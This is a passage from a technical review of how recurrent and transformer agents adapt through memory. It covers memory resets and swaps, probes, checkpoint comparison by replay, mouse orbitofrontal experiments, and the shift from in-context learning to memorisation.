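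Akkaya and colleagues trained the policy entirely in simulation. They started with a single environment, and a procedure called automatic domain randomization widened the ranges of friction, gravity, cube size and many other parameters whenever the policy did well enough at the edge of the current range. The policy contained an LSTM with 1,024 units and never received the parameter values. They based the approach directly on RL², replacing unknown payouts with unknown physics. They used "meta-learning" to mean that the policy learns, during a run, how its current environment responds to its actions.

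They then ran 10,000 simulated trials, each with a target of 50 flips, in which only the LSTM's state could change. Without interference, the first flip took longest. The average time per flip then settled at about 4 seconds, roughly 1.6 seconds less than the first, and failures were most common early. In further sets of trials, they intervened after flip 10 and again after flip 30.

Resetting the LSTM's state made the time per flip jump and then fall again. The physics and the weights had stayed the same, so the state must have held something that made the hand faster. However, the jump was smaller than the delay at the start of a trial, and the failure rate stayed close to zero.

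When Akkaya and colleagues drew new values for all the physics parameters but kept the memory, the time per flip also jumped and then fell, and the hand failed more often than after a memory reset. They suggest that the policy kept acting in ways that suited the old physics. If so, wrong information did more harm than no information, as one would expect if the memory describes a particular environment. But a grip that holds at one level of friction may slip at another, whatever the memory contains. Changing the physics and clearing the memory at the same time would help to separate the two explanations, because clearing the memory should prevent some of the failures if stale information causes them.

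In the last set of trials, they disabled a randomly chosen joint midway. The failure rate jumped and then gradually declined. For comparison, they ran trials with a joint disabled from the start, in which the hand kept improving over all 50 flips but never matched an undamaged hand. The hands with a joint disabled midway never quite caught up with those that had one disabled from the start.

Akkaya and colleagues offer two explanations for this gap. The policy may have "locked in" some information in its recurrent state and become harder to adjust, or it may have had less practice with the fault, since the other policy was always at least ten flips ahead. Comparing the two groups after equal practice would help to decide between these explanations. A hand that lost its joint after flip 10 is on its fifteenth flip with the fault at flip 25, so its performance there should be compared with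 flip 15 of a hand damaged from the start. If the gap disappears, the difference in practice explains it. If it remains, the older memory is probably interfering, and clearing it when the joint breaks should help. The comparison is cleanest before flip 30, when the program disabled a joint again. If the first joint was still disabled, the hand then had two faults and the comparison group only one.

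Face rotations gave similar results to flips. On the physical hand, Akkaya and colleagues noticed that the policy seemed more likely to drop the cube after having trouble with one rotation for a while. They suspect that the LSTM had lost information about flips because the cube had barely moved for several seconds, though they did not measure this.

### Progress stored in the position of the cube

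The jump after a memory reset was smaller than the initial delay because a reset leaves the cube where it is. Each trial began with the cube in a random position, but by flip 10 the hand had moved it somewhere more convenient. The jump therefore measures how much the memory contributes when the cube is already well placed, which may be less than it contributes at the start.

The reverse experiment keeps the memory and restarts the robot. In *LocoFormer*, Liu, Pathak and Agarwal (2025) used reinforcement learning to train a transformer to walk with many randomly generated robots, keeping its memory when a robot fell and started again. They tested it in simulation on ten new robots, with and without five seconds of practice before the measured attempt. On TRON1, a two-legged robot without ankles, practice raised the average score for progress towards a goal from 0.87 to 0.96, out of a maximum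 of 1. The average across all ten robots rose only from 0.96 to 0.98, since most had little room to improve. Restarting removes any advantage of position, so a gain that remains afterwards has to come from the memory.

### Short-term tracking

A reset also erases information that an agent needs from one moment to the next. The hand's policy received noisy positions for the fingertips and the cube but no velocities, so it had to combine several recent observations to estimate how fast the cube was moving. A policy trained with fixed physics would need to do the same, and it would also perform worse for a while after a reset, even though it had nothing to learn about its environment.

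Clearing an agent's memory can remove a skill without erasing what the agent has learned. In *Remember Less, Adapt Longer*, Wang, Xue and colleagues (2026) placed an agent in a T-shaped maze and gave it a cue at the first step that indicated which way to turn at the end of a 128-cell corridor. The agent always turned correctly. When they repeatedly cleared its long-term memory along the corridor, it did no better than an agent that always makes the same turn, although it had lost only the remembered cue.

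The duration of the slowdown after a memory reset helps indicate its cause. The hand's policy acted every 0.08 seconds, so it could rebuild a velocity estimate in well under a second. A slowdown that lasts several flips therefore suggests that the reset erased something else too. The average time for the first flip after a reset cannot separate the two effects. A better control would apply the same reset to a policy trained on fixed physics with the same inputs, and subtract that policy's slowdown from the original policy's. Changing the physics instead of resetting the memory avoids most of the problem, because the estimates of recent motion stay in memory.

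### Averages over the runs that survive

A trial ended early if the hand dropped the cube or ran out of time. If the average at each flip includes every trial that reached that flip, a policy can appear to learn when it does not.

A policy that never adapts can seem to get faster because its slow trials drop out. Suppose half of its trials are in an easy environment, where each flip takes 4 seconds and always succeeds, and half are in a hard one, where each flip takes 8 seconds and has a one in ten chance of ending the trial. The average time at flip 1 is 6 seconds. Only about 14% of the hard trials reach flip 20, so the average there is about 4.5 seconds. This apparent gain of 1.5 seconds is close to the improvement in the real experiment.

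To avoid this problem, Akkaya and colleagues calculated the times only from trials that reached all 50 flips. In the example, this gives a flat line at about 4 seconds, because the same trials contribute to every point. The decline they observed in a fixed set of trials is therefore good evidence of adaptation. However, the times come only from trials in which nothing went badly wrong, and these probably had easier physics than average.

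This correction does not apply to the failure rates, which have to include failed trials. In the example, the failure rate falls from 5% at flip 1 to about 1.2% among the trials that reach flip 20, again without any learning. Drawing new physics restores the original mix of easy and hard environments and returns the failure rate to 5%. The same selection could partly explain the hand's results. By flip 10, many of the hardest environments had dropped out, so a memory reset affected mostly easy trials, while new physics made some of them hard again. The higher failure rate after the change of physics is therefore weaker evidence of a stale memory than it first appears, and the flip times are better evidence that the policy adapts.

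### Reading the contents of the hand's memory

Akkaya and colleagues also looked for information about the environment in the LSTM's internal state. Their probe, a small separate network, took the sum of the LSTM's hidden state and cell state and predicted the probability that an environment parameter lay above the average of its range. Guessing would be right about half the time. They trained the probe on one set of simulated environments and tested it on another.

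At the first step the probe did little better than guessing. As the hand manipulated the cube, accuracy rose above 80% for cube size but stayed between 50% and 60% for mass. Akkaya and colleagues think this difference reflects which information is useful to the policy, since increasing the cube's size hinders rotation more than increasing its mass. In support of this, the probe found more information about mass in a policy that reoriented a plain block. That policy tossed the block around, which made weight more relevant.

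A probe's low score for one parameter does not show that the memory lacks relevant information. In *RAPTOR*, Eschmann, Albani and Loianno (2025) trained a small recurrent network to fly many different quadrotors. They point out that such a controller needs only the quantities that affect how the vehicle responds, such as its thrust-to-weight ratio. A probe for weight alone could therefore fail even if the network kept an accurate estimate of that ratio.

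A second probe assigned the cube's size to one of eight equal ranges. If all eight are equally likely, the uncertainty is 3 bits. The uncertainty fell by about 0.9 bits in less than five seconds, roughly the time of the first flip, and eventually levelled off at about 2 bits, equivalent to four equally likely ranges. Akkaya and colleagues conclude that the policy stores only as much information as it needs to act optimally. But they trained this probe only on states from 4.8 seconds into the run, so the plateau may partly reflect the limits of the probe.

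They also compared four versions of the block policy, trained on increasingly varied environments. Accuracy for cube size after 4.8 seconds rose from 0.68 to 0.75, 0.79 and 0.83. We would expect this rise if varied training teaches a policy to identify its environment. But the versions with more varied training had also trained for longer, from 0.64 days for the first to 13.76 days for the third, so the comparison does not separate the effect of variety from that of training time.

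Even a perfect probe shows only that information is present in the network. Cube size affects where the fingertips end up, so any network that receives fingertip positions may encode cube size, whether or not this affects the next action. To find out whether the agent uses the information, an experimenter has to change it and watch what the agent does.

### Swapping in another lifetime's memory

Wang, Xue and colleagues did this with an agent whose memory has two parts. A buffer holds up to 32 recent steps in full, and a fixed-size summary holds what the agent has kept from earlier steps. Whenever the buffer fills, the network rewrites the summary and the buffer starts again empty. In one task, the agent searches a dark room of 8 by 8 cells for a hidden key and then a hidden door. It makes repeated attempts in the same room, so it benefits from remembering where the key and door are.

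With the weights frozen, the experimenters replaced the agent's summary with one from a different room about halfway through the task, leaving the buffer and everything else unchanged. On its next attempt, the agent went to the other room's key location first far more often than it did with its own summary or an empty one. For the rest of the task, it also reached the door less often than an agent whose summary they had cleared once at the same point. A wrong memory was therefore worse than an empty one in the same room. The hand experiment could not establish this because the physics had changed too.

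In a card-counting task, the agent sees a stream of cards and has to report how many of a given category have appeared. After the summaries of two streams were swapped, the agent reported the counts implied by the other stream's summary until the next rewrite began to correct them. A linear probe could already read the true counts almost perfectly from an undisturbed summary, and the swap added evidence that the agent's answers depend on the counts stored there.

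The same study shows why clearing an agent's memory is a poor substitute for training an agent without it. In the card task, Wang, Xue and colleagues cleared one agent's summary at every rewrite and left its buffer intact. It did much worse than an agent trained without a summary from the start, because its weights relied on a summary, while the other agent had learned to make the most of its buffer. The drop in performance after a reset therefore measures how much a particular set of weights depends on memory, and can exaggerate how much the task requires it.

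They also moved agents to a new room every 500 steps without clearing any memory. The agent with the summary reached the door at least once in 34% of the later rooms, while the agent trained without a summary did so in 72%. Stored information about the previous room's layout may have misdirected the search, but the two agents also had different weights, and the experiment did not identify which stored information was responsible. When the agent with the summary found the door, it could return to it repeatedly, so it still completed more successful attempts per room, 9.4 against 1.9.

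An agent can improve after a memory reset even when its information was not out of date. Memo, an agent that adds a new summary every few dozen steps and keeps all the old ones, played the same maze repeatedly for 4,000 steps, eight times the length of its training tasks. It reached 19.5 goals in the first 500 steps but only 1.8 in the last 500. With its memory wiped before every attempt, it reached 22.2 in the last 500. The maze had not changed, so outdated information cannot explain the decline. Memo's performance may have fallen because its memory had grown much larger than it ever did in training.

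Even a swap can be hard to interpret if the only measure is whether the agent's actions change. Zhang, Xiang and Chen (2026), in *Memory That Changes Action Is Not Memory That Guides It*, tested robot policies in situations where current observations don't indicate the right choice. In one task, there are two trays, one of which holds a block. The robot lifts the block out and later has to put it back where it found it. By then both trays are empty, so the robot observes the same thing whichever tray the block came from. The experimenters created both histories, checked that the current inputs matched exactly, and gave the frozen policy one memory and then the other.

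The robot's movements differed between the two memories in all 64 pairs, but it chose the correct tray for both memories on every repetition in only 20 pairs. At a decision in another task, its movements again differed in every pair, but it headed for the same tray with either memory, so the memory affected the motion without determining the choice. To check that any effect came from the relevant fact, Zhang and colleagues also varied the route of a detour, an irrelevant part of the history, and required the effect of the original tray to hold on both routes.

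*Beyond Success Rate* (2026) reports a similar gap in robots that combine vision and language. Their behaviour changed when their memories were altered, but there was no clear evidence that they were using the relevant fact. A wrong memory is also not always worse than an empty one. In *Coding Agent Memory Post-training* (2026), blanking the saved notes of language-model agents cut their success rate by 14.1 percentage points, while substituting notes from another task cut it by 11.5.

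## Telling a changed adaptation rule from a changed memory state

Resets and swaps show what the memory contributes while the weights stay the same. If training has continued between two observations of an agent, its weights have changed too. The agent may behave differently because its memory holds something else, because it responds differently to the same experience, or for both reasons. To separate these causes, an experimenter needs a checkpoint (a saved copy of the weights) from each point in training.

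### Replaying the same histories through two checkpoints

Letting both checkpoints play the same task is a poor comparison, because each chooses its own actions and so gathers its own data. If the later checkpoint is slightly more likely to start with arm A of a bandit, it soon has more results from A than the earlier one, and by the fiftieth pull their memory states differ as well as their weights.

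The experimenter can give both checkpoints the same evidence by replaying a recorded history of observations, actions and rewards, with each network starting from its own initial memory state. At each step, both networks compute their action probabilities, but the experimenter feeds them the recorded action and reward instead of letting them act. Because both networks receive the same history, any difference in their probabilities comes from the weights.

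If two checkpoints differ at the empty history, before any evidence has arrived, the starting point has changed. If they agree there but diverge after the same results, the adaptation rule has changed. A difference at the start usually carries over into later steps, so the experimenter has to allow for it. With two actions, a convenient way to do this is to compare changes in log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), where p is the probability of one of the actions. Suppose one checkpoint starts with log-odds of 0 for the left arm and another with 1, and a reward on the left adds 1.2 in both. The probability of choosing left rises from 0.50 to 0.77 in the first and from 0.73 to 0.90 in the second. The two reactions are the same size in log-odds, although the second looks smaller in probability.

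Two agents that act the same with an empty history can still learn differently. Suppose the counting agent from the earlier bandit example starts with the prior Beta(1,1) for each arm, and a second version starts with Beta(10,10). Both choose at random on the first pull. After five wins and three losses on arm A and a single win on arm B, the first agent prefers B, with a mean of 2/3 against 6/10 for A. The second prefers A, with 15/28 (about 0.54) against 11/21 (about 0.52) for B, because one win hardly changes its estimate for B.

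The second agent behaves exactly as the first would after nine wins and nine losses on each arm. Because a stronger prior and a longer history can produce the same behavior, both memories have to start empty. If a checkpoint seems to learn more slowly than an earlier one, we can test whether extra experience would account for the difference by replaying a balanced record like this to the earlier checkpoint before the test history.

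A test can't replay every possible history, so it needs a sample. Even a two-armed bandit with rewards of 1 or 0 allows 4¹⁰, or 1,048,576, different records of ten pulls. The sample should include records from both checkpoints and some from an agent that acts at random, with results reported separately for each source. A well-trained agent almost never pulls a losing arm twenty times in a row, so training has hardly shaped its response to such a record, and a difference between the checkpoints on that record may have little effect on behavior in practice.

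Almost any two checkpoints will differ in some way. In *The Phenomenon of Policy Churn* (2022), Schaul, Barreto and colleagues studied agents that estimate the value of each action and take the highest-valued one. In a typical set-up, with an agent learning Atari games, a handful of updates changed the preferred action in a large fraction of states. Outputs can also shift in agents with a separate policy network, even for states that were not in the latest batch of training data, according to *Improving Deep Reinforcement Learning by Reducing the Chain Effect of Value and Policy Churn* (2024).

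A comparison therefore needs a baseline for ordinary churn. The experimenter can save several checkpoints a few updates apart around each of the two dates, then check whether they differ more between the dates than within each group. Comparing action probabilities also helps, because the preferred action can flip when two options are nearly tied, even if their probabilities have barely moved.

### A worked example

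A hypothetical agent chooses between left and right and remembers only the last three rewards. Each reward counts as +1 if it came from the left and −1 if it came from the right. The log-odds of choosing left are a weighted sum of these three numbers. At the first checkpoint, the weights are 1.2 for the latest reward, 0.6 for the one before and 0.3 for the oldest. At the second checkpoint, all three weights are 0.4. With no rewards in memory, the agent chooses left half the time at both checkpoints.

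| Latest reward | Second latest | Oldest | P(left), first checkpoint | P(left), second checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| left | left | left | 0.89 | 0.77 |
| left | left | right | 0.82 | 0.60 |
| left | right | left | 0.71 | 0.60 |
| right | left | left | 0.43 | 0.60 |
| right | right | right | 0.11 | 0.23 |

In the first checkpoint's column, the rule is the same in every row, so the shift from strongly favouring left to strongly favouring right comes from the memory state alone. Each row compares the two checkpoints' rules on the same evidence. The fourth row separates them most clearly, since the first checkpoint follows the latest reward and leans right, while the second counts all three rewards equally and leans left. An experimenter who replayed only unbroken runs of rewards would have concluded that the second checkpoint was a more hesitant version of the first.

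The same table can separate the effects of memory and weights on an observed change. Suppose someone saw the agent at the first checkpoint after three left rewards and at the second after three right rewards. The probability of choosing left fell from 0.89 to 0.23. Changing only the history would have lowered it to 0.11, and changing only the weights would have lowered it to 0.77. Most of the fall came from memory, and the new rule made the fall smaller.

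Cosine similarity summarises how similar the two rules are in a single number. It treats each set of three weights as an arrow and takes the cosine of the angle between the two arrows, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. This equals the sum of the pairwise products of the weights, divided by the product of the arrows' lengths. Here that gives 0.84 / (1.375 × 0.693) = 0.88, an angle of about 28 degrees.

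Cosine similarity compares only the proportions of the weights. Doubling the first checkpoint's weights to 2.4, 1.2 and 0.6 leaves the similarity at 1, but the probability of choosing left after three left rewards rises from 0.89 to 0.985. Past rewards keep the same relative importance but influence the new agent's choices more strongly. Detecting this change also requires comparing the sizes of the weights.

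### Why hidden states should stay with their own weights

Copying the hidden state from the first checkpoint into the second can mislead, because training may have changed how the network encodes information. This kind of swap is one of the best tests available when the weights are identical.

Copying a memory state from one network into another can wrongly suggest that the adaptation rule has changed drastically, as a network with one hidden unit shows. Suppose the unit's activity is a tanh function of its input, so the activity lies between −1 and 1, and that it reaches 0.8 after several rewards on the left. A positive output weight turns this into a preference for left. If we reverse the signs of the unit's input weights, bias and output weight, the same rewards produce an activity of −0.8, which the negative output weight turns back into a preference for left. The new network responds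 to every history exactly as the old one did, so replaying the same histories through both correctly shows no change. But if someone copies the old state of 0.8 into the new network, it chooses right.

Trained networks show milder versions of this. *Learning continually with representational drift* (2025) defines representational drift as a change in how a network represents a task without a change in its performance. In *Continual-learning rules shape representational drift* (2026), a recurrent network learned a series of tasks while rehearsing earlier ones. Its performance stayed stable, but the similarity of its hidden-state trajectories between checkpoints, measured as a correlation, fell to 0.59 for the checkpoints furthest apart.

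The same problem affects probes. In *Not all solutions are created equal* (2026), the weights of a deep linear network drifted randomly among settings that all compute the same function. A decoder fitted to the hidden layer at the start quickly lost accuracy, although the network's behaviour had not changed. If a probe trained on one checkpoint fails on a later one, the experimenter should refit it before concluding that the information is gone, because the information may still be there in another form.

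An experimenter can transfer a history between checkpoints more safely than a hidden state, because each checkpoint encodes the history for itself. This also makes transformers easier to compare, as long as the experimenter transfers the raw record of observations, actions and rewards. Many implementations cache the network's intermediate results for past steps to save computing time. Like a hidden state, these results depend on the weights that produced them, so the experimenter should not transfer them between checkpoints.

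### Mice and networks on a reversal task

An experimenter can't save a checkpoint of a mouse or clear its memory, so Hattori, Hedrick and colleagues (2023), in *Meta-reinforcement learning via orbitofrontal cortex*, had to use each mouse's free choices to estimate how it responded to its history. They were testing Wang and colleagues' hypothesis that slow synaptic changes build a faster learning process that runs in prefrontal activity.

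The mice chose between two spouts by licking left or right. On each trial the program loaded a water reward into each spout with probability 0.6 on one side and 0.1 on the other, or 0.525 and 0.175. The better side changed every 60 to 80 trials without a signal. A loaded reward stayed in its spout until the mouse collected it, so a neglected spout became more likely to hold one. After eight choices in a row of a 0.6 spout, the 0.1 spout holds a reward with probability 1 − 0.9⁹, or about 0.61, and is briefly the better choice.

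Hattori and colleagues also trained five recurrent networks on this task. They updated the weights only between sessions of 500 trials, to force the networks to adapt within a session through their activity. The networks used plain tanh units without the gates of an LSTM, so they could carry information forward only through their recurrent connections.

To describe how an animal or a network used its history in a given session, Hattori and colleagues fitted a logistic regression to its choices:

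ln(P_L / (1 − P_L)) = Σᵢ βᵣ,ᵢ (r_L − r_R) + Σᵢ β_c,ᵢ (c_L − c_R) + bias.

P_L is the probability of choosing left, i indexes the last five trials, r_L and r_R are 1 if that trial was rewarded on the left or right, and c_L and c_R are 1 if the choice was left or right. The rule is the one from the worked example, with more terms. The five reward weights βᵣ,₁ to βᵣ,₅ form a vector that Hattori and colleagues call the policy axis for reward history, and the five choice weights form another. "Policy" here means how choices depend on history, so a change of axis is evidence about this history policy, whereas the momentary policy shifts from trial to trial.

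Over the training sessions, both mice and networks came to rely more on recent rewards. The direction of the policy axis changed a lot from one early session to the next, then stabilised. Mice and networks ended up with different rules, however. The networks also developed a tendency to alternate sides regardless of reward, which exploits the way rewards accumulate in the unchosen spout. The mice did not, and mostly learned to favour whichever side had the higher loading probability.

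Regression is a weaker substitute for replay. It pools the histories that the animal happened to produce and assumes that each past reward adds a fixed amount to the log-odds. A mouse that reacts more strongly to a missing reward after a long winning run violates that assumption. The regression weights for a session can also change while the adaptation rule stays the same. For example, the counting agent responds less to each new result as its counts grow, so regressions on its early and late pulls could give different weights.

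Measurement error complicates the finding that the axis settled, because random error changes the estimated direction of the reward weights more when the weights are small. Suppose the true weights keep the same proportions and each weight's estimate has a standard error of 0.1. If the true weight vector has a length of 0.2, the estimates from two sessions will have a cosine similarity of roughly 0.44. If its length grows to 1, the similarity rises to about 0.95. So a growing reliance on reward could by itself produce some of the apparent stabilisation. Fitting the regression separately to alternate blocks of one session would show how much similarity to expect when the rule has not changed.

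### Blocking plasticity in learners and in experts

Hattori and colleagues also blocked synaptic plasticity, the process that changes the strength of connections between neurons. They did this by inhibiting CaMKII, an enzyme that many synapses need in order to strengthen. They used a virus to make neurons in the orbitofrontal cortex, a part of the prefrontal cortex behind the eyes, produce a protein that inhibits CaMKII under blue light. The protein prevents new strengthening but leaves already strengthened synapses unchanged. In slices of brain tissue, stimulation made the neurons' contact points grow in the dark but not under blue light.

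In the first experiment, light reached the orbitofrontal cortex for three seconds after every choice throughout 30 training sessions. Five mice had the inhibitor, and five controls from the same litters had only a fluorescent marker. The trainer did not know which mice had the inhibitor. The groups performed alike during the first five sessions. From the sixth session on, the mice with blocked plasticity chose the better side less often and relied less on recent rewards, and their policy axis took longer to settle. They engaged with the task as usual and showed no abnormal preference for one side, so a general loss of ability or motivation is unlikely to explain these differences.

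The second experiment applied the same block to mice that had already learned. Five other mice trained without the inhibiting light until their use of history had been stable for a week, then had ten sessions with the light and ten without it, on alternating days. Hattori and colleagues detected no difference in performance or in reliance on history. These mice still followed the reversals within each session during the block.

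Together, the two experiments suggest that this form of plasticity helps build the adaptation rule and that a mouse can use the finished rule without it. In the terms used for artificial agents, blocking the plasticity interferes with the outer loop and spares the inner loop. The comparison between learners and experts makes the result informative. If the light had impaired both groups, the inhibitor might just have disrupted the orbitofrontal cortex, and if it had impaired neither, the light might have been too weak to matter.

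This argument has gaps. The inhibitor acts on one form of plasticity in one region, and Hattori and colleagues say they can't exclude others, such as short-lived changes in how much transmitter a neuron releases. The block slowed learning but did not stop it, so other forms of plasticity or other regions probably contributed. With five experts, the experiment could have missed a modest effect, although using each expert as its own control made the comparison more sensitive.

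The statistics for the first experiment also deserve caution. For two of the three training periods, the differences in choosing the better side have P-values below 0.0001. The methods section describes a test with a term for the training day but none for the individual mouse, while the figure legend describes one that accounts for the individual. If the methods section is right, the test treated repeated sessions from the same mouse as independent, and the P-values overstate the evidence from ten mice. The evidence on lasting harm after 30 sessions of light is even weaker, because the check compared recordings from one mouse with the inhibitor and one without.

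### Silencing the activity

If the fast process runs in neural activity, disturbing that activity should impair experts immediately. Hattori and colleagues first tested this in their networks by silencing 30% of the recurrent units just before the choice on about 13% of trials. On those trials, the networks' choices depended less on history.

In six expert mice, red light switched on inhibitory neurons in the orbitofrontal cortex on both sides of the brain, again on about 13% of trials. The light stayed on from half a second into the pause after the previous trial until the end of the waiting period before the next choice. On these trials the mice largely stopped using reward history and fell back on a preference for one side that didn't depend on recent rewards. Their choices were no more random than before. Five control mice without the light-sensitive protein received the same light and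 showed no significant change.

To test whether the light simply pushed the animals to one side, Hattori and colleagues silenced one hemisphere at a time in four more mice, alternating hemispheres from day to day for 177 sessions in total. The mice again relied less on reward history, but the direction of their side preference drifted slowly over days and did not depend on which hemisphere was silenced. The orbitofrontal cortex therefore seems to supply the influence of past rewards, while something else supplies the fixed preference.

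The effect lasted only one choice. On the following trials the mice largely returned to using their reward history, including, it seems, what they had learned before the silencing. A recurrent agent, by contrast, has to gather the information again after a memory reset. The mouse's record of recent rewards must have survived in other regions, or in the orbitofrontal cortex in a form that several seconds of silencing did not erase. Short-lived synaptic changes, which the plasticity experiment could not exclude, would be one such form. The silencing shows that orbitofrontal activity is necessary for acting on reward history, but it is weaker evidence that this activity stores the history.

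### A neural code that settles as the rule does

Hattori and colleagues also followed the same neurons across sessions, imaging 14 groups of cells in seven mice. They fitted a simple learning model to each animal's choices to estimate how highly it valued each side, then tried to predict those values from neural activity with a decoder. Two unrelated quantities can appear linked if both drift slowly over a session. To reduce this risk, the decoder predicted the change in value from one trial to the next using the change in activity over the same interval.

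With training, activity in the mice carried more information about the sum of the two sides' values and about the value of the side just chosen. Information about the difference between the two values, which should drive the choice most directly, did not increase significantly. In the networks, all three signals became stronger.

The decoder's weights, one for each neuron, form a coding axis. Hattori and colleagues compared this axis between sessions in the same way as the policy axis. In both mice and networks, the coding axis shifted considerably early in training and became more stable later. Pairs of sessions with similar coding axes tended to have similar policy axes. This link held in analyses of only later sessions, or only sessions in which the decoder worked well, so noisy early estimates are unlikely to explain all of it.

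A more stable code and a more stable rule could both result from the same synaptic changes, so the correlation does not establish that the first caused the second. It does show how much a code can change while a rule is forming. A hidden state from an early session would have represented something different in the later network.

### When further training moves knowledge into the weights

Comparing checkpoints can reveal a change that the usual measures of training miss. If the same tasks recur during training, a network can do well on them either by working out the answer from its context or by storing the answer in its weights. Both strategies give the same results on the training tasks, so performance can stay high while one replaces the other.

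Research on this began with transformers trained to label images. In 2022, Chan and colleagues found that a transformer was more likely to learn from its context if related items appeared close together in the training data and if there were many classes. Singh, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, ran a similar experiment but trained for up to 50 million steps in most runs instead of 500,000.

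Each training sequence contained eight images of handwritten characters with their labels, followed by a ninth image for the model to label. Three of the eight showed the same character as the ninth, so the model could copy the label from the context. But every character kept the same label throughout training, so the model could memorise the labels instead. To see which it was doing, Singh and colleagues used test sequences in which the characters had new labels, 0 or 1, assigned at random each time. Only a model that reads the labels from its context can do better than chance on these sequences.

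Accuracy on the test sequences rose and later fell, while the loss on the training data continued to decrease. The model gradually relied more on labels stored in its weights. Deeper models showed the same decline, and increasing the number of classes only slowed it. Penalizing large weights seemed to prevent the decline. The ability had looked permanent because the earlier experiment stopped before accuracy peaked.

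Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025) later found, in *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*, that the final strategy was more complicated than plain memorisation. They used a small two-layer transformer with two labelled images of characters in each context, and scored every checkpoint on the same kinds of test sequence, a method similar to comparison by replay. The most revealing sequences swapped the labels of the two images. If a character had carried label 24 throughout training and the context now gave it 25, a model that follows its context should answer 25, and one that relies on its weights should answer 24.

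Early in training, the model mostly followed the context. By the end, it gave the memorised label every time, but it still needed that label to appear somewhere in the context. When the context contained neither the matching image nor its label, the model did little better than chance. It used its weights to decide which of the labels in the context belonged to the image. Blanking the context would therefore have hurt performance at both the early and late checkpoints, so a memory reset could not have distinguished them. Swapping the labels could, because the two rules give different answers to the same history.

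Singh and colleagues then located the change by replacing the second layer of each checkpoint with the second layer from the end of training. This made little difference for checkpoints after the earliest phase, so the switch in strategy had to come from the first layer. In another version of the task, the context contained the exact picture to be labelled, which made copying easier, and the model kept using its context until training ended.

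Turnbull and Simon (2026), in *You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning*, explain why training should eventually favour memorisation. Each task in their setting is a hidden rule, y = βx plus noise, where β can be a single slope or a list of them. The model sees several examples of x and y and predicts y for a new x. During training, β comes from a fixed set of tasks. The best possible predictor on those tasks stores each β and averages the stored values, weighting each by how well it fits the examples, in proportion to exp(−Σ(yᵢ − βxᵢ)² / 2ε²), where ε is the size of the noise. The best predictor for new tasks estimates β directly from the examples.

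Suppose training contained only the slopes 1 and 3, ε is 0.5, and the context holds four examples, all with x = 1. If each has y = 2.2, the memorising predictor estimates a slope of almost exactly 3, the nearer of the two training slopes. The general predictor, whose prior favours slopes near zero, estimates 2.07, which is much closer to the truth. But if each example has y = 3, the memorising predictor gives 3.00 and the general one only 2.82. Continued training therefore favours memorising, because it is slightly better on the training tasks, even though it is much worse on new ones.

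The general solution appears first because it is simpler. Turnbull and Simon prove this for approximations of a kernel method, a type of model with fixed features that predicts from similarity to past examples. In their theory, as the amount of data grows, the model learns the average training task, then something close to the general solution, and then the individual tasks. Experiments matched the predicted curves up to 50,000 samples, but the predictions from there to 10¹² samples are untested. With the same number of training tasks, transformers memorised much later when the set of tasks looked more like a random draw from a bell curve.

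The shift can happen at different times for different tasks. In *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026), the fraction of training tasks that a model had memorised followed an S-shaped curve over training. A checkpoint from partway through training could handle some tasks by recall and others by inference, so the result of replaying histories may depend on which tasks they come from.

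Memorisation also does not necessarily destroy the earlier rule. Bernstein, Goddard and colleagues (2026), in *Fisher information and the geometry of memorization in neural networks*, trained small transformers on a similar regression problem until they overfitted to the training tasks. They then removed the weight components that had little influence on the model's output across the data as a whole. In the feedforward part of the middle block, this made the model worse on the training tasks but better on new ones, recovering roughly half of the performance it had lost since its best checkpoint. In the attention part of the same block, removing components only did harm.

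All of these experiments trained models to predict correct answers, and it is uncertain how far their results apply to agents that learn from reward. The risk of memorisation should depend on the training tasks. *Softmax ≥ Linear* (2025), another study of classification, points out that a model can't memorise mappings that change with every context, and its main training runs used about 410 million different mappings. The RL² bandit tasks are similar because each lifetime used newly drawn payout probabilities. An agent that trains for a long time on a fixed set of mazes is closer to the conditions in which models came to rely on memorisation.

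Unlike a predictor, an agent influences what evidence it sees. An agent that has begun to rely on stored knowledge may explore less in an unfamiliar maze and so never collect the evidence that would correct it. Its poor results could then come from bad exploration, from a failure to use what it observes, or both. One can test this by giving the later checkpoint a recording of an earlier checkpoint thoroughly exploring the same maze. If the later checkpoint then heads for the target, it can still use the evidence and has only stopped gathering it.

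## Telling the learning of a new task from the recognition of a familiar one

Suppose an agent with frozen weights is tested on a task it did not see in training and does much better on its tenth attempt than on its first. Resetting its memory can show that the improvement lies in the memory state, but not how much the agent has learned, because two very different adaptation rules can produce the same rising performance curve. The agent may have a general learning rule that would work on many kinds of task. Or it may use task inference to identify which of the tasks covered in training it is facing, then apply a solution already stored in its weights.

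Take an agent in a dark room of 9 by 9 cells, one of which is an invisible goal. The agent knows its own position and gets a reward when it stands on the goal. If training covered all 81 possible goals, a simple agent that relies on task inference could act according to

π(a | Hₜ) = Σ_z p(z | Hₜ) π_z(a | oₜ),

where z runs over the training tasks, p(z | Hₜ) is the probability of each task given the history, and π_z is the stored policy for that task. Each cell that the agent visits without a reward rules out one goal, and a reward rules out all but one. Only the probabilities change, and the 81 stored policies stay as they were. An agent that ran something like Q-learning in its activations would also reach the goal sooner with practice. The difference would appear in a task for which the sum has no suitable entry, such as a room with two goals that pay only in a certain order.

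Moeini and colleagues mention a version of this as a hypothesis about RL² and other early agents, which did well mainly on tasks close to those in training. Under this hypothesis, the agent looks for the training tasks most similar to the new one and behaves as if it were in one of them.

### Algorithm distillation

The early agents learned to adapt by earning reward. Laskin, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *In-Context Reinforcement Learning with Algorithm Distillation*, tried to copy a learning algorithm directly. They ran an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm, the source, separately on each of many tasks and saved the full history of each run, from the early, poor episodes to the late, competent ones. They then trained a transformer on stretches of several episodes from these histories to predict each of the source's actions from what preceded it. The training loss was −Σ log P_θ(aₜ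 | hₜ₋₁, oₜ), where P_θ is the probability the transformer gives to the source's action aₜ, hₜ₋₁ is the earlier history and oₜ is the current observation.

The source improves over the course of a history, so a transformer that sees several episodes at once can predict the next action well only if it anticipates some of that improvement. At test time, the weights are frozen and the context starts empty. As the transformer acts, its own experience fills the context, and the oldest steps drop out once the context is full.

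| Environment | What differs between tasks | Episode length | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bandit | which of 10 arms pay | 100 pulls | UCB |
| Dark Room | goal cell, 9 × 9 grid | 20 steps | A3C |
| Dark Room (Hard) | goal cell, 17 × 17 grid, one reward per episode | 20 steps | A3C |
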